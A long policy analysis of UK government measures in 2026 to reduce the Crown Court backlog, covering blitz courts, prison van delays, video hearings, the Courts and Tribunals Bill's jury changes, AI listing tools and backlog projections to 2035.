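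In his February statement, Lammy mentioned drug possession and commercial burglary as the next offences for blitz courts. Two weeks later, Sackman listed sentencing hearings, breaches of court orders and trials with no civilian witnesses. The lists overlap because drug possession trials often depend only on police evidence, but commercial burglary trials usually involve a civilian witness, such as a shopkeeper. Neither extension appears to have started by early December. If the courts sit five days a week, the first 500 days would last until about spring 2027, so the other cases may have to wait unless London adds courtrooms or runs out of assault cases.

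### Do other cases wait longer?

Blitzes could delay other cases, because a judge hearing a case of assault on a police officer can't hear a rape trial at the same time. Sackman answered that blitzes were meant to "increase overall throughput rather than divert resources from other cases", and that HMCTS would monitor waiting times for unintended delays. But the two Old Bailey courtrooms were already part of London's capacity, so the blitz added no courtrooms.

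Nationally, there was some slack. The Crown Court has over 500 courtrooms, and it sat for 9,019 days in April 2026, according to Sackman (2026), in *Crown Court*. That is about 450 courtrooms on each working day. The April total was also 268 days higher than a year earlier, and the blitz could have used at most about 40 of them. So the Crown Court as a whole could have held the blitz without cutting its other work. (The total was higher still in April 2024, at 9,571, but that month had one more working day.)

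These figures don't settle the question for London, because judges and criminal barristers are scarcer than rooms. A barrister whose case gets an early date at the Old Bailey may have to give up another case. The blitz frees the slots its cases had in 2028 or 2030, but this does little for someone whose trial is due this winter. To find out whether other cases suffered, HMCTS could compare waiting times for London's other trials before and during the blitz with those in a similar city.

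Blitz courts also conflict somewhat with the new listing rules, which normally give low priority to cases that rest mainly on police evidence. A blitz moves some of these cases to the front of the queue because they are quick, which is justified only if it saves enough time to help everyone else.

### Do defendants feel pressed to plead guilty?

Leveson wanted judges to offer an indication of the likely sentence in every Crown Court case, whether or not the defence asked for one. In July the Judiciary of England and Wales rejected this, partly because it thought the risk of "undue pressure" on defendants outweighed the possible benefits. The plans for blitz courts don't include such an offer. For a guilty defendant on bail, an earlier trial mostly removes the advantage of delay, which seems fair.

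Short notice is more worrying. On 3 April the LCCSA said that firms with cases listed that month would hear by early the following week, so some defendants could have had only a few weeks to prepare for a trial they had expected years later. The association urged solicitors to raise problems as soon as possible and to warn their clients. A defendant whose usual barrister is busy, or who needs a psychiatric report, might plead guilty because their defence isn't ready.

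These defendants may include many people in that position. Revolving Doors, a charity that works with people who repeatedly come into contact with the justice system, fears that police and prosecutors are using the offence against people in a mental health crisis. One woman told the charity that she felt a police officer's hand on her shoulder during a fight outside a pub, thought it was her opponent's and lashed out. She was about 21 and had hoped to become a social worker. A lawyer would need time to examine a case like hers, because it could matter a great deal whether she knew who was behind her.

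*Assault of an Emergency Worker* (Wolcke, 2025) reports that convictions for assaulting an emergency worker rose from 348 in 2018, the year the offence was created, to over 14,000 in 2024. The increase doesn't prove that prosecutors overuse the charge, because a new offence starts from a low number. But Revolving Doors says the official data are too broad to show how many cases began with a mental health emergency. HMCTS could at least publish the shares of blitz-court defendants who pleaded guilty, were acquitted or asked for more time, and compare them with the shares for the same offence at other courts.

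### How prisoners get to court

A trial can't normally start without the defendant. The Prisoner Escort and Custody Service (PECS), a team in the prison service, manages two private contracts to bring prisoners to court. GEOAmey covers Wales and the north of England, and Serco covers the south. PECS co-ordinates about 600,000 movements a year between prisons, police stations and courts. The contractors' staff also guard prisoners in the dock, so a late van can leave other courtrooms short of dock officers.

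The contractor has to produce the prisoner before the start time set by the judge. The Bar Council's *Barristers’ observations on the late delivery of prisoners to court* quotes penalties of over £600 for every 15 minutes of delay in the Crown Court and £375 in the magistrates' courts. A five-hour delay in the Crown Court would therefore cost the contractor at least £12,000, but only if it was at fault. The contractor pays nothing for a delay of the same length if the prison failed to bring the prisoner to the van.

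The official figures for late or missing prisoners are low. In 2025, Prisoner Escort and Custody Services (PECS) failures caused 176 ineffective trials in the Crown Court, or 2% of the total, and 885 (4%) in the magistrates' courts, according to Sackman's *Prisoner Escorts* (2026). Lay Observers' *Broken journeys broken system* (2025) gives 186 missed appearances for 2024, up 151% on 2019. Lay Observers are volunteers who check how people are treated in court cells and prison vans. Their figure probably covers only the Crown Court, in which case the problem eased slightly in 2025.

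These counts of ineffective trials leave out trials that start late but still go ahead. One barrister described a five-week trial with five defendants who never all arrived on time. The court lost at least an hour every day, or about five full court days (25 hours) in total. In another case, a judge, four barristers and 25 potential jurors waited until 3pm to begin a six-week drugs trial because the prison van had not collected the defendants until after 1pm.

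A minister told Parliament that contractors had met their targets more than 99.8% of the time in the year to February 2025. Barristers find this hard to believe. Between 12 February and 8 June 2026, they sent the Bar Council 213 reports of late prisoners, involving 69 courts and 59 prisons.

The survey alone doesn't disprove the official figure. If the 99.8% is a share of all movements, it would allow about 1,200 failures a year, and barristers were reporting delays at a rate of under 700 a year. But most barristers probably don't report every delay, and some reports covered weeks of late starts. The more likely explanation for the difference is that the official figure measures whether the contractor kept to the contract, while barristers count every morning the defendant isn't in the dock. The prison service has reviewed its data for 15 courts, but the results are confidential.

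### Would bus lanes make much difference?

Prison vans could already use bus lanes in Manchester, Salford, Bristol and Nottingham when Lammy spoke. Councils can open their bus lanes to the vans, so the plan didn't need a new law. The ministry promised to work with the Department for Transport on guidance for every local authority. Sackman said in late March that officials were also working with Transport for London to retime traffic signals so that the vans would be more likely to get a green light.

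In London, TfL reported benefits from a trial that let non-emergency ambulances for Guy's and St Thomas' hospitals use bus lanes. London also had 2,080 traffic signals that could give buses priority, according to Highways News' *TfL unveils five-year plan to cut congestion and transform London's road network*. That may make the pilot easier, although the vans would have to work with the signal system. Neither the four cities nor TfL appears to have published how many minutes prison vans have saved.

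Traffic causes some delays, especially at city-centre courts, but Hyde reported that Leveson called it only "one of the many reasons" for late arrivals. No published figure shows what share of delays it causes. When barristers in the Bar Council's survey were given a reason for the delay, they were usually told that the van had left the prison late or had to go somewhere else first, that the prison said the defendant had refused to come, or that the prison had no order to produce the defendant. Almost a third were given no reason.

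The length of the delays is a better guide to what faster journeys could achieve.

| Length of delay | Reports to the Bar Council |
|---|---|
| 15 or 30 minutes | 14 |
| Between 30 minutes and an hour | 32 |
| 1 hour | 40 |
| 2 hours | 34 |
| 3 or 4 hours | 38 |
| 5 hours or more | 52 |
| Hearing adjourned or held without the defendant | 3 |

A bus lane that saved 15 minutes on every journey would have prevented few of these delays. Only 14 of the 213 reports, about 7%, were of delays of half an hour or less. Barristers may not bother to report short delays, so the true share is probably higher. But bus lanes can't fix most of the long delays, because a van that leaves prison two hours late would still arrive an hour and three-quarters late. They are still worth opening because they cost little and can help a van that visits several courts in one morning.

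Staffing seems to be a bigger problem. In April 2026 the GMB union surveyed Serco's escort staff in the East of England, and 93% said there were too few people and vans. Unions have an interest in publishing such results, but the Lay Observers report similar problems. At Basingstoke, a ten-minute trip from the police station was badly delayed because a member of staff was ill and the replacement had to come from Poole, over 90 minutes away.

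Some delays start in the court building rather than with traffic or the contractor. At one Crown Court in the Midlands, custody staff refused to accept any prisoners because HMCTS had just had the cells painted and the smell was too strong. The barrister who reported it thought this had affected about ten courtrooms.

Lammy's more useful promise was an oversight body, chaired by the courts and prisons ministers, to examine the whole journey from the prison cell to the dock. This could deal with cases where the prison, the contractor and the court blame each other. Leveson also wanted ministers to renegotiate the contracts when possible, with tougher targets, according to The Independent. That would help most if the new targets measured when the defendant reached the courtroom. Leveson was already complaining in a 2015 newsletter, cited by the online magazine The Justice Gap, that contractors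 only had to deliver 90% of prisoners as planned.

Sackman was still setting up the oversight body at the end of March. The Lay Observers' *Annual report 2024 2025* (2026) found that delays, avoidable journeys and late arrivals remained common, though conditions in court cells had improved.

### Case co-ordinators

Many trials fail because nobody noticed in time that a report was missing or a witness had moved. Judges can hold a hearing to chase the lawyers, but that uses court time. Case co-ordinators are specialist staff who would find and solve these problems earlier.

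In February Lammy said they would have "delegated judicial powers", meaning they could make some routine decisions for a judge. The ministry's announcements don't list those powers. A sensible example would be giving the prosecution another week to send a document when the defence doesn't object. If they could also order a late party to hand over evidence, they would be much more useful than the staff who run the new case progression meetings.

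In the judges' own review, a working group found that the existing rules for preparing cases were sound but that compliance was "uneven and inconsistent". The judges also agreed in July that courts should not routinely hold hearings just to make lawyers follow directions, so someone else will have to chase lawyers who don't.

HMCTS had already piloted the co-ordinator role in the Crown Court, but the February and October announcements include no results from the pilot. In October the Ministry of Justice promised up to £5 million to put co-ordinators in every Crown Court. That is at most about £60,000 for each of the court's 84 buildings, enough for roughly one person including overheads, and large courts would need several.

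If each building's single co-ordinator prevented one ineffective trial a month, there would be about 1,000 fewer a year, or 13% of the roughly 7,500 in 2025. That is nearly six times the number caused by PECS. This is only a hypothetical calculation, but the ministry could easily test it by comparing the pilot courts with others of a similar size.

### What "remote first" means

A prisoner who appears by video doesn't need a van, and barristers can avoid a day's travel for a ten-minute hearing, which matters when there are too few of them. In February Lammy promised investment in video equipment and backed a "remote first" principle that senior judges were working on for hearings other than trials.

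The guidance that Baroness Carr issued on 6 July sets out what should normally happen at each type of hearing, but judges can always decide otherwise in the interests of justice.

| Hearing | Normal arrangement for an adult in custody |
|---|---|
| First hearing in a magistrates' court | Video, if the police station has the facilities |
| Plea and trial preparation hearing | Not covered by the presumption in favour of video |
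| Other Crown Court hearings before trial | Video |
| Trial | In person |
| Sentencing | Video, if the judge thinks it is in the interests of justice |
| Confiscation and similar orders | Video |

Police and expert witnesses can normally give evidence at a trial by video, but only if the evidence is limited or unlikely to face much challenge and their credibility isn't a central issue. Leveson's proposal went further and would have let them use video by default. The police and prosecutors are working on arrangements to make video evidence more common. An officer who has to confirm one date could then do so from the police station and return to work.

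Leveson wanted defendants to come to court for sentencing only if someone was going to read out a victim's statement. The judges kept more discretion and will also consider whether the victim or the victim's family is attending, how severe the sentence might be and whether important facts are in dispute. Some victims want to see the offender in the dock, and seeing them on a screen might not feel the same.

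### Virtual courts and remand hearings

The ministry announced two video pilots in October. The first lets courts in London and Sheffield transfer hearings digitally to judges elsewhere in the country. It covers sentencing and case management but not trials, according to Scottish Legal News. London has a quarter of the Crown Court backlog, so a judge with a free afternoon in another city could take some of its shorter hearings while a London judge tries a case.

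The remote hearings pilot would make better use of judges' time without adding to it. The gain depends on how often judges elsewhere are free, and most courts have backlogs of their own. *UK justice ministry rolls out technology for remote hearings pilot* (Carolino, 2026) reported that anyone taking part can ask for a hearing in person, and that expansion will depend on an evaluation and the judges' approval. The ministry says tens of thousands of fully or partly remote hearings already take place each month.

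In the other pilot, of virtual remand hearings, people the police have charged and kept in custody will make their first appearance in the magistrates' court by video from the police station. They can go home from there if the court releases them, and will need one van journey instead of two if it sends them to prison.

Some police stations already hold these hearings. In July the judges said that the main purpose of the pilot was to help HMCTS and other agencies deal with practical and staffing problems. One likely problem is that police have to guard people who would otherwise be in the court's cells. The ministry said "early predictions" suggested that the technology could help to reduce the backlog, but it didn't publish those predictions. Any effect on the Crown Court would be indirect, because these are magistrates' court hearings. They might free vans and dock staff for Crown Court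 trials.

### Is video fair, and does it work?

A short hearing by video would spare some prisoners much of the hardship of being taken to court. Barristers told the Bar Council about defendants who spent hours in vans or cells, sometimes without food or access to a toilet. One heavily pregnant woman was very upset by repeated delays, and her barrister thought the delays had contributed to her becoming unwell.

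The main drawback of video hearings is their effect on private conversations between defendants and their lawyers. A barrister who meets a client in the cells can go through the papers and notice if the client is confused or frightened. This is harder over a video link, especially with someone who has learning difficulties or needs an interpreter. In its 2025 submission, the Bar Council supported virtual courtrooms for most short matters but insisted that defendants should attend the plea and trial preparation hearing in person. The judges' guidance does not require that, but it excludes this hearing from the presumption in favour of video.

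In one case on the Northern Circuit, a hearing due at 10.30am didn't start until 4pm because the prisoner arrived late. The prosecutor had left and joined by video. The interpreter couldn't attend at all, so the prisoner and the barrister couldn't talk, and the hearing achieved nothing. If everyone had planned to use video from the start, the interpreter might have been able to attend. The judges say work is under way to give prisoners better access to their lawyers before hearings.

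In a 2025 survey of barristers, 40% named the inconsistent approach to remote hearings as a problem, almost as many as named the backlog (44%). The new guidance should help make the approach more consistent, if judges follow it.

Equipment may be harder to fix. One in five respondents to a Law Society survey last year said that court technology was "not at all" fit for purpose, and lawyers complained about software faults and a shortage of working plug sockets. People with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond. Still, if the video link fails during a sentencing hearing, the court has to wait or start again, much as it does when a prison van is late. Anyone evaluating the pilots should therefore count the hearings that start late or fail because of the technology, as well as the journeys saved.

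## What changed after Lammy left office in July 2026?

Most of Lammy's February plan needed money or the judges' agreement, but his plan to cut the number of jury trials needed an Act of Parliament. The Bill was still in the House of Commons on 20 July 2026, when Andy Burnham became prime minister and Alex Norris replaced Lammy as Justice Secretary. Sarah Sackman stayed as courts minister. Eleven weeks later, Norris dropped most of the proposed judge-only trials but kept the rest of the structural reform.

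### Which defendants would have lost a jury

The Courts and Tribunals Bill was meant to keep more cases in the magistrates' courts. Magistrates can impose up to 12 months in prison. According to the legal charity JUSTICE, the Bill would let ministers raise that limit to 18 or 24 months by secondary legislation, which doesn't need a new Act. Defendants charged with an "either way" offence, which can be tried in a magistrates' court or the Crown Court, would lose their right to insist on a jury.

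For cases that still went to the Crown Court and had a likely sentence of up to three years, the Bill created a Bench Division, in which a judge alone would decide whether the defendant was guilty. The table shows what would happen to three people who deny burglary and want a jury, if ministers raised the magistrates' limit to 18 months.

| Likely sentence | Before the Bill | Lammy's Bill | Norris's version |
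|---|---|---|---|
| 15 months | Jury | Magistrates | Magistrates |
| Two and a half years | Jury | Judge alone | Jury |
| Five years | Jury | Jury | Jury |

Norris's decision helps only the defendant in the middle row. The defendant facing 15 months loses the choice of a jury under either version, and would also find it harder to appeal. Anyone convicted by magistrates can now have the whole case reheard in the Crown Court. Under the Bill they would need permission, and the Crown Court would consider only the issues the permission covered. Magistrates could also give this defendant a longer sentence than they can now, so any mistake they made would matter more and be harder to correct.

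### The arguments about juries

Ministers thought the courts were using juries on cases that didn't need them. Valerie Vaz MP's *Courts and Tribunals Bill* (2026) summarises the aim as freeing juries for more serious matters. Lammy also expected judge-only trials to be about 20% quicker.

Ministers had a separate argument against letting defendants choose. The Ministry of Justice's *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster* (2026) promised to stop "criminals accused of relatively minor crimes" from gaming the system by electing a jury trial to try to avoid prison. People accused of a crime aren't criminals unless a court convicts them. Long delays do give a guilty defendant a reason to choose the Crown Court, since the witnesses may give up. But an innocent defendant may choose it too, believing that 12 jurors are less likely to make a mistake. The ministry did not estimate how many defendants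 were in each group.

Barristers wanted to increase the court's capacity instead. *Leveson's Independent Review of Criminal Courts*, a paper by their professional body, the Bar Council, proposed raising prosecution and defence fees by 15% so that enough barristers would take publicly funded cases. It also proposed more flexible procedural rules. Barristers would gain from higher fees, but the shortage of experienced criminal lawyers is real, and judge-only trials need lawyers as much as jury trials do.

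In its *CBA Response to Sir Brian Leveson's Review (Part 2)* (2026), the Criminal Bar Association broadly welcomed the efficiency proposals and expected to support most if not all of them, but it wanted more careful thought about how to carry out the changes to disclosure and the use of AI. Ministers could therefore have had the Bar's support for much of the February plan if they had left jury trials unchanged.

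JUSTICE strongly opposed restricting jury trials and told MPs that the Bill went further than Leveson had recommended. He had wanted two magistrates to sit with the judge, but the Bill left them out, so members of the public would have no part in the verdict. JUSTICE also listed judge-only fraud trials as an example of the Bill going further, although Leveson had recommended those himself.

The Justice Committee, a cross-party group of MPs that scrutinises the ministry, published its *1st Report* (2026) on 10 June. The report concluded that the government should have provided more concrete evidence, alongside the Bill, that judge-only trials save time. This was a serious criticism because saving time was the main reason for having them. The Canadian evidence that these trials save time consists of lawyers' estimates.

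### Norris changes course

On 4 October Norris announced that the government would scrap the Bench Division, saying he had "heard the strength of feeling" about it. The Irish Times reported the decision more bluntly in *Britain scraps heavily criticised plans to curb jury trials after backlash* (2026). The Bar Council welcomed the decision, according to Family Law's *Bar Council hails government decision to scrap jury trial plans*.

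Norris did not say that Lammy had overestimated the savings. In its formal reply to the Justice Committee four days later, the government said it had considered the committee's evidence and the views of others, and that parliamentary scrutiny should have "a meaningful impact on legislation". So the ministry dropped the policy without settling whether it would have worked. Lammy's backlog projections had relied on the savings, so they now have a gap.

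| Part of the Bill | After 4 October |
|---|---|
| Judge-only trials for likely sentences of up to three years | Dropped |
| Judge-only trials for technical and lengthy fraud and financial cases | Kept |
| Longer sentences in magistrates' courts | Kept |
| Courts, not defendants, decide where an either way case is heard | Kept |
| Permission needed to appeal from a magistrates' court | Kept |
| Duty to consider the effects on ethnic minorities and people of different backgrounds | Added |

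The ministry's later announcements overstated the retreat. On 12 October the Ministry of Justice said it would amend the Bill to "remove proposals to limit jury trials". But a defendant who can no longer insist on a jury has less access to one, and the fraud trials will have no jury. Almost all the cases that stay in the Crown Court for trial will still have a jury, but fewer cases will reach a Crown Court trial.

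Ministers defended judge-only fraud trials as a way to spare jurors the personal and financial burden of months-long trials. This is a stronger argument than the one for the Bench Division because it doesn't depend on a disputed estimate of time saved. The fraud measure also affects far fewer defendants than the Bench Division does.

An independent reviewer will lead the work on how the reforms affect ethnic minorities. Lammy's 2017 review of the justice system found that juries convicted defendants from different ethnic groups at similar rates. If magistrates' conviction rates vary more by ethnicity, moving cases to them would make the system less fair. The reviewer would need data on verdicts from both magistrates' courts and the Crown Court to find out.

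Norris said dropping the Bench Division would let the government start on its other reforms "far earlier". That is plausible for the rest of the Bill, which had been stuck, but less so for measures that never needed the Bill, such as video hearings and AI. The judges' new listing rules had come into force three days before the announcement.

### Can magistrates take the extra cases?

With the Bench Division gone, the structural reform depends mostly on the magistrates' courts. The Justice Committee was "not convinced" that they could cope, according to Scottish Legal News' *Westminster's Justice Committee welcomes defeat of juryless trials*. There were about 15,000 magistrates in 2025, and the committee considered the target of 21,000 by 2029 "unrealistic" because earlier recruitment campaigns had fallen far short and too many magistrates leave.

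The government replied that it was on track. It had appointed 655 magistrates between April and June 2026, compared with 384 in the same months of 2025 and 215 in 2024. That is a big improvement, but the figures cover only people who joined. At 655 a quarter, the government would appoint about 7,900 magistrates in the three years to March 2029. If there were still 15,000 magistrates at the start of that period, it would need a net gain of 6,000, so no more than about 620 a year, or roughly 4%, could leave. If more leave, recruitment has to keep rising.

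New magistrates also need legal advisers, and the committee found a "chronic shortage" of qualified people for that job. Recruiting more magistrates would make the shortage worse. The committee also recommended a plan for many more salaried district judges, which would probably be the quickest way to add capacity, though a district judge costs much more than unpaid magistrates.

MPs also worried that the process for deciding which court hears a case would be too rigid once defendants had no say in it. Ministers replied that magistrates already had enough flexibility. They conceded more on appeals, accepting that every magistrates' court must have working audio recording before the new system begins. A court can rehear a case from the beginning without a record of the first trial, but a court deciding whether to allow an appeal may need to know what a witness said. The Bill could therefore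 create a new demand for transcripts from magistrates' courts, which have never had to produce many, and a new use for AI transcription.

### The Bill's progress to December

The Commons approved the Bill in principle on 10 March by 304 votes to 203, according to Beyond the Vote's *Courts and Tribunals Bill* (2026). A committee of MPs finished examining it line by line on 28 April. The Bill was carried over into the new session of Parliament in May but did not return to the full House for debate until 13 October, nine days after Norris's announcement.

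After a wait of more than five months, MPs completed both of the Bill's remaining Commons stages in one day. The Hansard Society's *Parliament Matters Bulletin* (2026), a weekly preview from a charity that studies Parliament, had asked whether rushed scrutiny would leave the court reforms inadequately tested. The concern is reasonable, because the Bill that MPs passed relied much more heavily on magistrates than the version their committee had examined in the spring.

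| Date in 2026 | Stage |
|---|---|
| 25 February | Introduced in the Commons |
| 10 March | Commons second reading |
| 28 April | Commons committee stage ends |
| 13 October | Commons report stage and third reading |
| 27 October | Lords second reading |
| 10 and 16 November | Lords committee stage |
| 1 December | Lords report stage |

These dates come from UK Parliament's *Courts and Tribunals Bill* (2026). Two Lords committees also reported on the Bill in November. One deals with the constitution and the other with the powers Bills give to ministers, such as the power in this Bill to raise magistrates' sentencing limit.

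In early December the Bill still needed a third reading in the Lords, and MPs would then have to consider any changes the Lords had made. So nine months after the February speech, none of the structural reforms was in force. The longer sentences will come into force later still, because ministers have to make regulations after the Bill becomes law.

### The full response to Leveson

The government published its full response on 12 October, 15 months after the first part of Leveson's review and eight months after the second. It covered all 180 recommendations, 45 on structure and 135 on efficiency. The Ministry of Justice said it had accepted the "overwhelming majority" outright or in principle, but did not specify in its announcement how many it had accepted each way. A government can accept a recommendation in principle without giving it a budget or a date.

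Ministers funded two measures in the announcement, with £17.4 million for first hearings by video from police stations and up to £5 million for case co-ordinators. Together that is about 0.8% of the year's settlement for courts and tribunals. It is unclear whether the money comes from that settlement or is extra.

Overall, the new ministers kept the February technology promises. Video advanced the most, with a budget and a planned pilot where Lammy had offered only general support. Ministers also widened the plan to film more judges. On the same day, they laid legislation that could allow broadcasts from the Administrative Court, which reviews public bodies' decisions, and of the Chief Magistrate's sentencing remarks.

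The government gave AI less prominence. On 4 October Sackman named "using AI to support the listing of cases" first among the steps the response would set out, ahead of virtual hearings and getting defendants to court on time. Eight days later, the ministry announced the response without mentioning AI, although it had accepted several of Leveson's recommendations on the technology. The video pilot alone will cost more than the £12 million that Lammy set aside in February for AI across the whole justice system.

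Neither Norris nor Sackman announced that any of the AI tools had been dropped. But Lammy had set no delivery dates for them, so it is hard to tell whether a tool is late or ministers have quietly abandoned it.

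## How much of the backlog could the plan remove?

In 2025 the Crown Court received 120,693 cases and completed 114,490, so about 5% more completions would have stopped the backlog growing. The shortfall is larger when measured in sitting days. The Ministry of Justice's impact assessment for Lammy's Bill, *Courts and Tribunals Bill (Structural Criminal Court Reform)* (2026), puts demand at about 130,000 sitting days a year, against 111,250 funded in 2025/26. The two measures probably differ because cases with guilty pleas finish quickly while long trials pile up. Jury trials were 12% of the cases completed in the year to September 2025 but took 64% of the hearing time, according to the ministry's factsheet on the Bill, *Criminal Court Reform*.

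A measure can reduce the backlog by keeping cases out of the Crown Court or by helping it to complete more of them.

| What the measure does | Examples | Official estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps cases out | No right to insist on a jury; longer sentences in magistrates' courts | 24,000 sitting days a year, before overlaps |
| Adds courtroom time | Uncapped sitting days | 5,750 more days a year by 2028/29 |
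| Shortens trials | Judge-only trials | 5,200 days a year, of which Norris dropped 5,000 |
| Prevents wasted days | J-AI, listing rules, case co-ordinators, faster prison vans | None for AI |
| Saves staff time | Justice Transcribe, summaries of case papers | None |

Even where saving staff time doesn't shorten the queue, it could help probation cope if faster courts send it people sooner. The ministry expects the original reforms to require an average of 410 extra probation staff. If Justice Transcribe saved the forecast 450,000 hours a year, that would equal the work of roughly 270 full-time staff.

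### Lammy's projections for 2035

| Scenario | Crown Court sitting days | Backlog in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| No extra investment | 111,250 a year | About 200,000 |
| Investment | Rising to 117,000 a year by 2028/29 | 174,000 |
| Investment and the original reforms | 117,000 a year, with demand cut by 27,000 | 87,000 |

On these figures, investment removes 26,000 cases and reform removes 87,000. The remaining backlog is also 87,000. (On a campaign website, the Ministry of Justice promises 118,000 fewer cases in total, which implies a starting point of 205,000 and about 31,000 from investment.) Even Lammy's full plan would therefore have left a slightly bigger backlog in 2035 than in 2026, and its main achievement would have been to prevent a much bigger one.

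Lammy gave no figure for how much of the backlog AI could remove. One chart in the factsheet has lines for "efficiencies", but its caption gives no values and doesn't separate the effect of AI from that of video hearings or prison vans. On its website, the ministry says only that it hopes efficiencies will bring the backlog back to sustainable levels over the next decade.

The forecasts become much less certain after 2030. The ministry normally projects five years ahead. To extend the forecasts to 2035, officials held demand and other factors constant, and they describe that part as "illustrative and experimental". Without reform, the projected backlog in 2035 ranges from 138,000 cases if demand stays at its current level to 204,000 if it grows faster than expected. That difference of 66,000 cases is more than twice the effect of the investment. Hyde reported that the ministry told journalists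 the projections had been independently audited, though an audit can check only the arithmetic and cannot confirm how many people the police will charge in future years.

Estimates of the future backlog have also risen. In July 2025, the Ministry of Justice's *Crown Court open caseload projections* (2025) gave a central figure of 104,500 for March 2029. Seven months later, Lammy said the backlog could reach 116,000 by 2029 even with his investment, while the website gives 113,000.

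The Institute for Government, a think tank, considers the ministry's approach sound and the result broadly in line with its own work. But it calls some of the assumptions highly uncertain, especially those about how many cases will stay in the magistrates' courts. According to the Bar Council, the institute expects the reforms to increase demand in those courts by 10–15%. They are already falling behind, having received 365,357 cases and completed 357,064 between April and June 2026, which left 380,230 open. A longer queue in the magistrates' courts could therefore offset some of the projected fall in the Crown Court backlog.

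### What "unlimited" sitting days add

Since 1 April 2026 there has been no financial limit on how many days the Crown Court can sit, but there aren't enough people to run many more. The ministry estimated that the system could manage at most 113,000 days in 2026/27, only 1,750 (1.6%) more than it had funded the year before.

The ministry's projections also allow a rough estimate of how each sitting day affects the backlog. With investment but no reform, the court would be about 22,000 days a year short in the early 2030s, and the backlog would grow by about 10,000 cases a year. Each missing day therefore adds just under half a case. At that rate, 1,750 extra days would mean about 800 fewer open cases after a year, or 1% of the backlog. The rate is low partly because the ministry expects courts to use new capacity on long, complex cases.

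In his written statement on the day of the speech, Lammy (2026) accepted that backlogs would keep rising even with no cap on sitting days. The 117,000 sitting days planned for 2028/29 are an assumption, because ministers and the Lady Chief Justice agree the number each year. The three-year funding deal may matter more than the lack of a cap, because training a judge or a criminal barrister takes years and HMCTS can plan recruitment better if it knows its budget in advance.

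Courtrooms are less scarce, with an average of 64 of the 516 Crown courtrooms not in use on working days between November 2025 and January 2026, according to the Free Speech Union's *Data shows Crown Court backlog is falling*. The union campaigns against the jury reforms, but its figure is consistent with the roughly 450 courtrooms in use in April. If all 64 had sat for 250 days a year, the Crown Court would have gained 16,000 sitting days a year, about three times what ministers plan to add by 2028/29.

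Each of those rooms would need a judge, court staff and lawyers. In 2024, 1,123 Crown Court trials were ineffective because an advocate couldn't attend, 15% of all ineffective trials. In New Law Journal's *Limits lifted on days in court to tackle backlog* (2026), the Law Society's president, Mark Evans, urged the ministry to ensure there were enough people to work on the cases. The government has raised criminal legal aid fees by £126 million a year, but it admits that the supply of lawyers will take time to recover.

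In April 2026, the first month without a cap, the court sat for about 3% more days than in April 2025. It would have needed a 17% increase to match current demand.

### Without the Bench Division

Norris said in October that judge-only trials would have been "complicated to implement" and would have slowed the other reforms. He promised that backlogs would start falling in this Parliament, which can last until summer 2029, but his announcement contained no new projection (Lithgow, 2026, *Court backlogs will still fall despite jury trials U-turn, Alex Norris says*).

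The original modelling gives a rough idea of what he gave up. The Bench Division was to save 5,000 of the 27,000 days a year, though the loss could be as low as 2,500 because magistrates will now hear some of the same cases. Nearly all of a one-off saving of about 3,500 days, from trying existing cases without a jury, has also gone. Over seven years the court would lose between 21,000 and 38,500 days. If it completes just under half a case a day, the backlog in 2035 would be roughly 97,000 to 105,000 instead of 87,000. This is not an official estimate. The government's page for the Bill lists an October appendix to the factsheet and a November paper on the magistrates' courts, which may have newer figures.

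Norris's promise is still plausible on the ministry's numbers. Officials expected the original package to cut the backlog by about 14,000 cases in its first year, mainly because fewer new cases would arrive, and he has kept the measures expected to achieve this. But the backlog would fall from a peak of around 100,000, so it could be shrinking before the next election and still be higher than it is now. After the first year, demand would be so close to capacity that the backlog might barely change.

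An earlier start would make up some of the loss. The ministry had assumed that the reforms would begin at the end of March 2028. Starting the remaining ones a year earlier would cut the backlog by about 10,000 cases, which matches the lower estimate of what Norris gave up. However, the ministry also said that the new computer systems could take up to 12 months after the Bill became law, followed by training. The Bill was still in the House of Lords in early December 2026, so starting a full year early looks unlikely unless most of that work was for the Bench Division.

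The savings from judge-only trials were always uncertain. The estimate that these trials would be 20% shorter came partly from a workshop in which HMCTS staff suggested a range of 10% to 30%. Hyde reported that the Institute for Government calculated in January that trials 20% shorter would save under 2% of total court time. The Free Speech Union contrasts this 2% with the 20% that ministers cite, but the ministers' figure covers the whole package, most of which works by sending cases to magistrates.

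### What better listing could add

The best argument for J-AI is that the Crown Court needs to get through more work each day. *Productivity in the Crown Court* (2025), a report from the Institute for Fiscal Studies, an economic research body, found that extra resources did not appear to have improved the court's performance. A slump in productivity after the pandemic was a major reason for the growing backlog. Allowing for harder cases, productivity was back to its pre-pandemic level by the end of 2024. The institute thinks it will very likely have to rise above that level for the government to make serious progress, and J-AI would have to produce that increase.

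HMCTS has published no results from the J-AI pilots, so any estimate has to start from the trials that don't go ahead as planned. Preventing overlisting, where a court schedules more trials than it can hear, would spare witnesses a wasted journey. It wouldn't increase the number of trials heard, because another trial is already using the courtroom.

Courtrooms are more likely to stand empty when trials crack or are ineffective for reasons other than overlisting. About 9,300 Crown Court trials cracked in 2025, and about 5,600 were ineffective for those other reasons, if overlisting's share was the same all year as in the last quarter. Together, these freed about 15,000 slots at short notice. Courts already refill many of them with other trials or sentencing hearings, but the main official statistics don't show how many. In the table, only the 15,000 comes from real data, and the percentages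 and the length of each gap are assumptions.

| | Cautious | Middle | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slots that come free each year | 15,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Share that courts can't refill now | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Days lost for each unfilled slot | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Share of lost days that J-AI recovers | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Extra days used each year | 375 | 1,500 | 4,500 |
| Fewer open cases after one year, at half a case a day | 190 | 750 | 2,250 |
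| Fewer open cases after seven years | 1,300 | 5,300 | 15,800 |

In the middle case, J-AI would help nearly as much as the first year of uncapped sitting days, and after seven years the backlog would be lower by about 7% of its present size. That would be a good return on software, especially if it cost only a few million pounds a year. But without structural reform, the court would need to do about 19% more work a day to keep up with demand in the 2030s, and the middle case's 1,500 days amount to little more than 1%.

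The optimistic case would recover almost as many days as the Bench Division was supposed to save, and no defendant would lose a jury trial. It would require every Crown Court to use the tool, listing officers to trust it, and lawyers and witnesses to attend at short notice. The assumed rate of half a case per sitting day may be too low for J-AI, because short gaps suit short cases and the Crown Court completes about one case per sitting day overall. If so, the reduction in the backlog could be up to twice as large.

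Case co-ordinators and the new listing rules are meant to stop many of the same court slots going unused, so adding separate estimates for them would count some of the savings twice. If the co-ordinators get more trials ready on time, J-AI will have fewer gaps in the schedule to fill.

### The backlog since the speech

| End of | Open Crown Court cases, as first published |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | 78,329 |
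| September 2025 | 79,619 |
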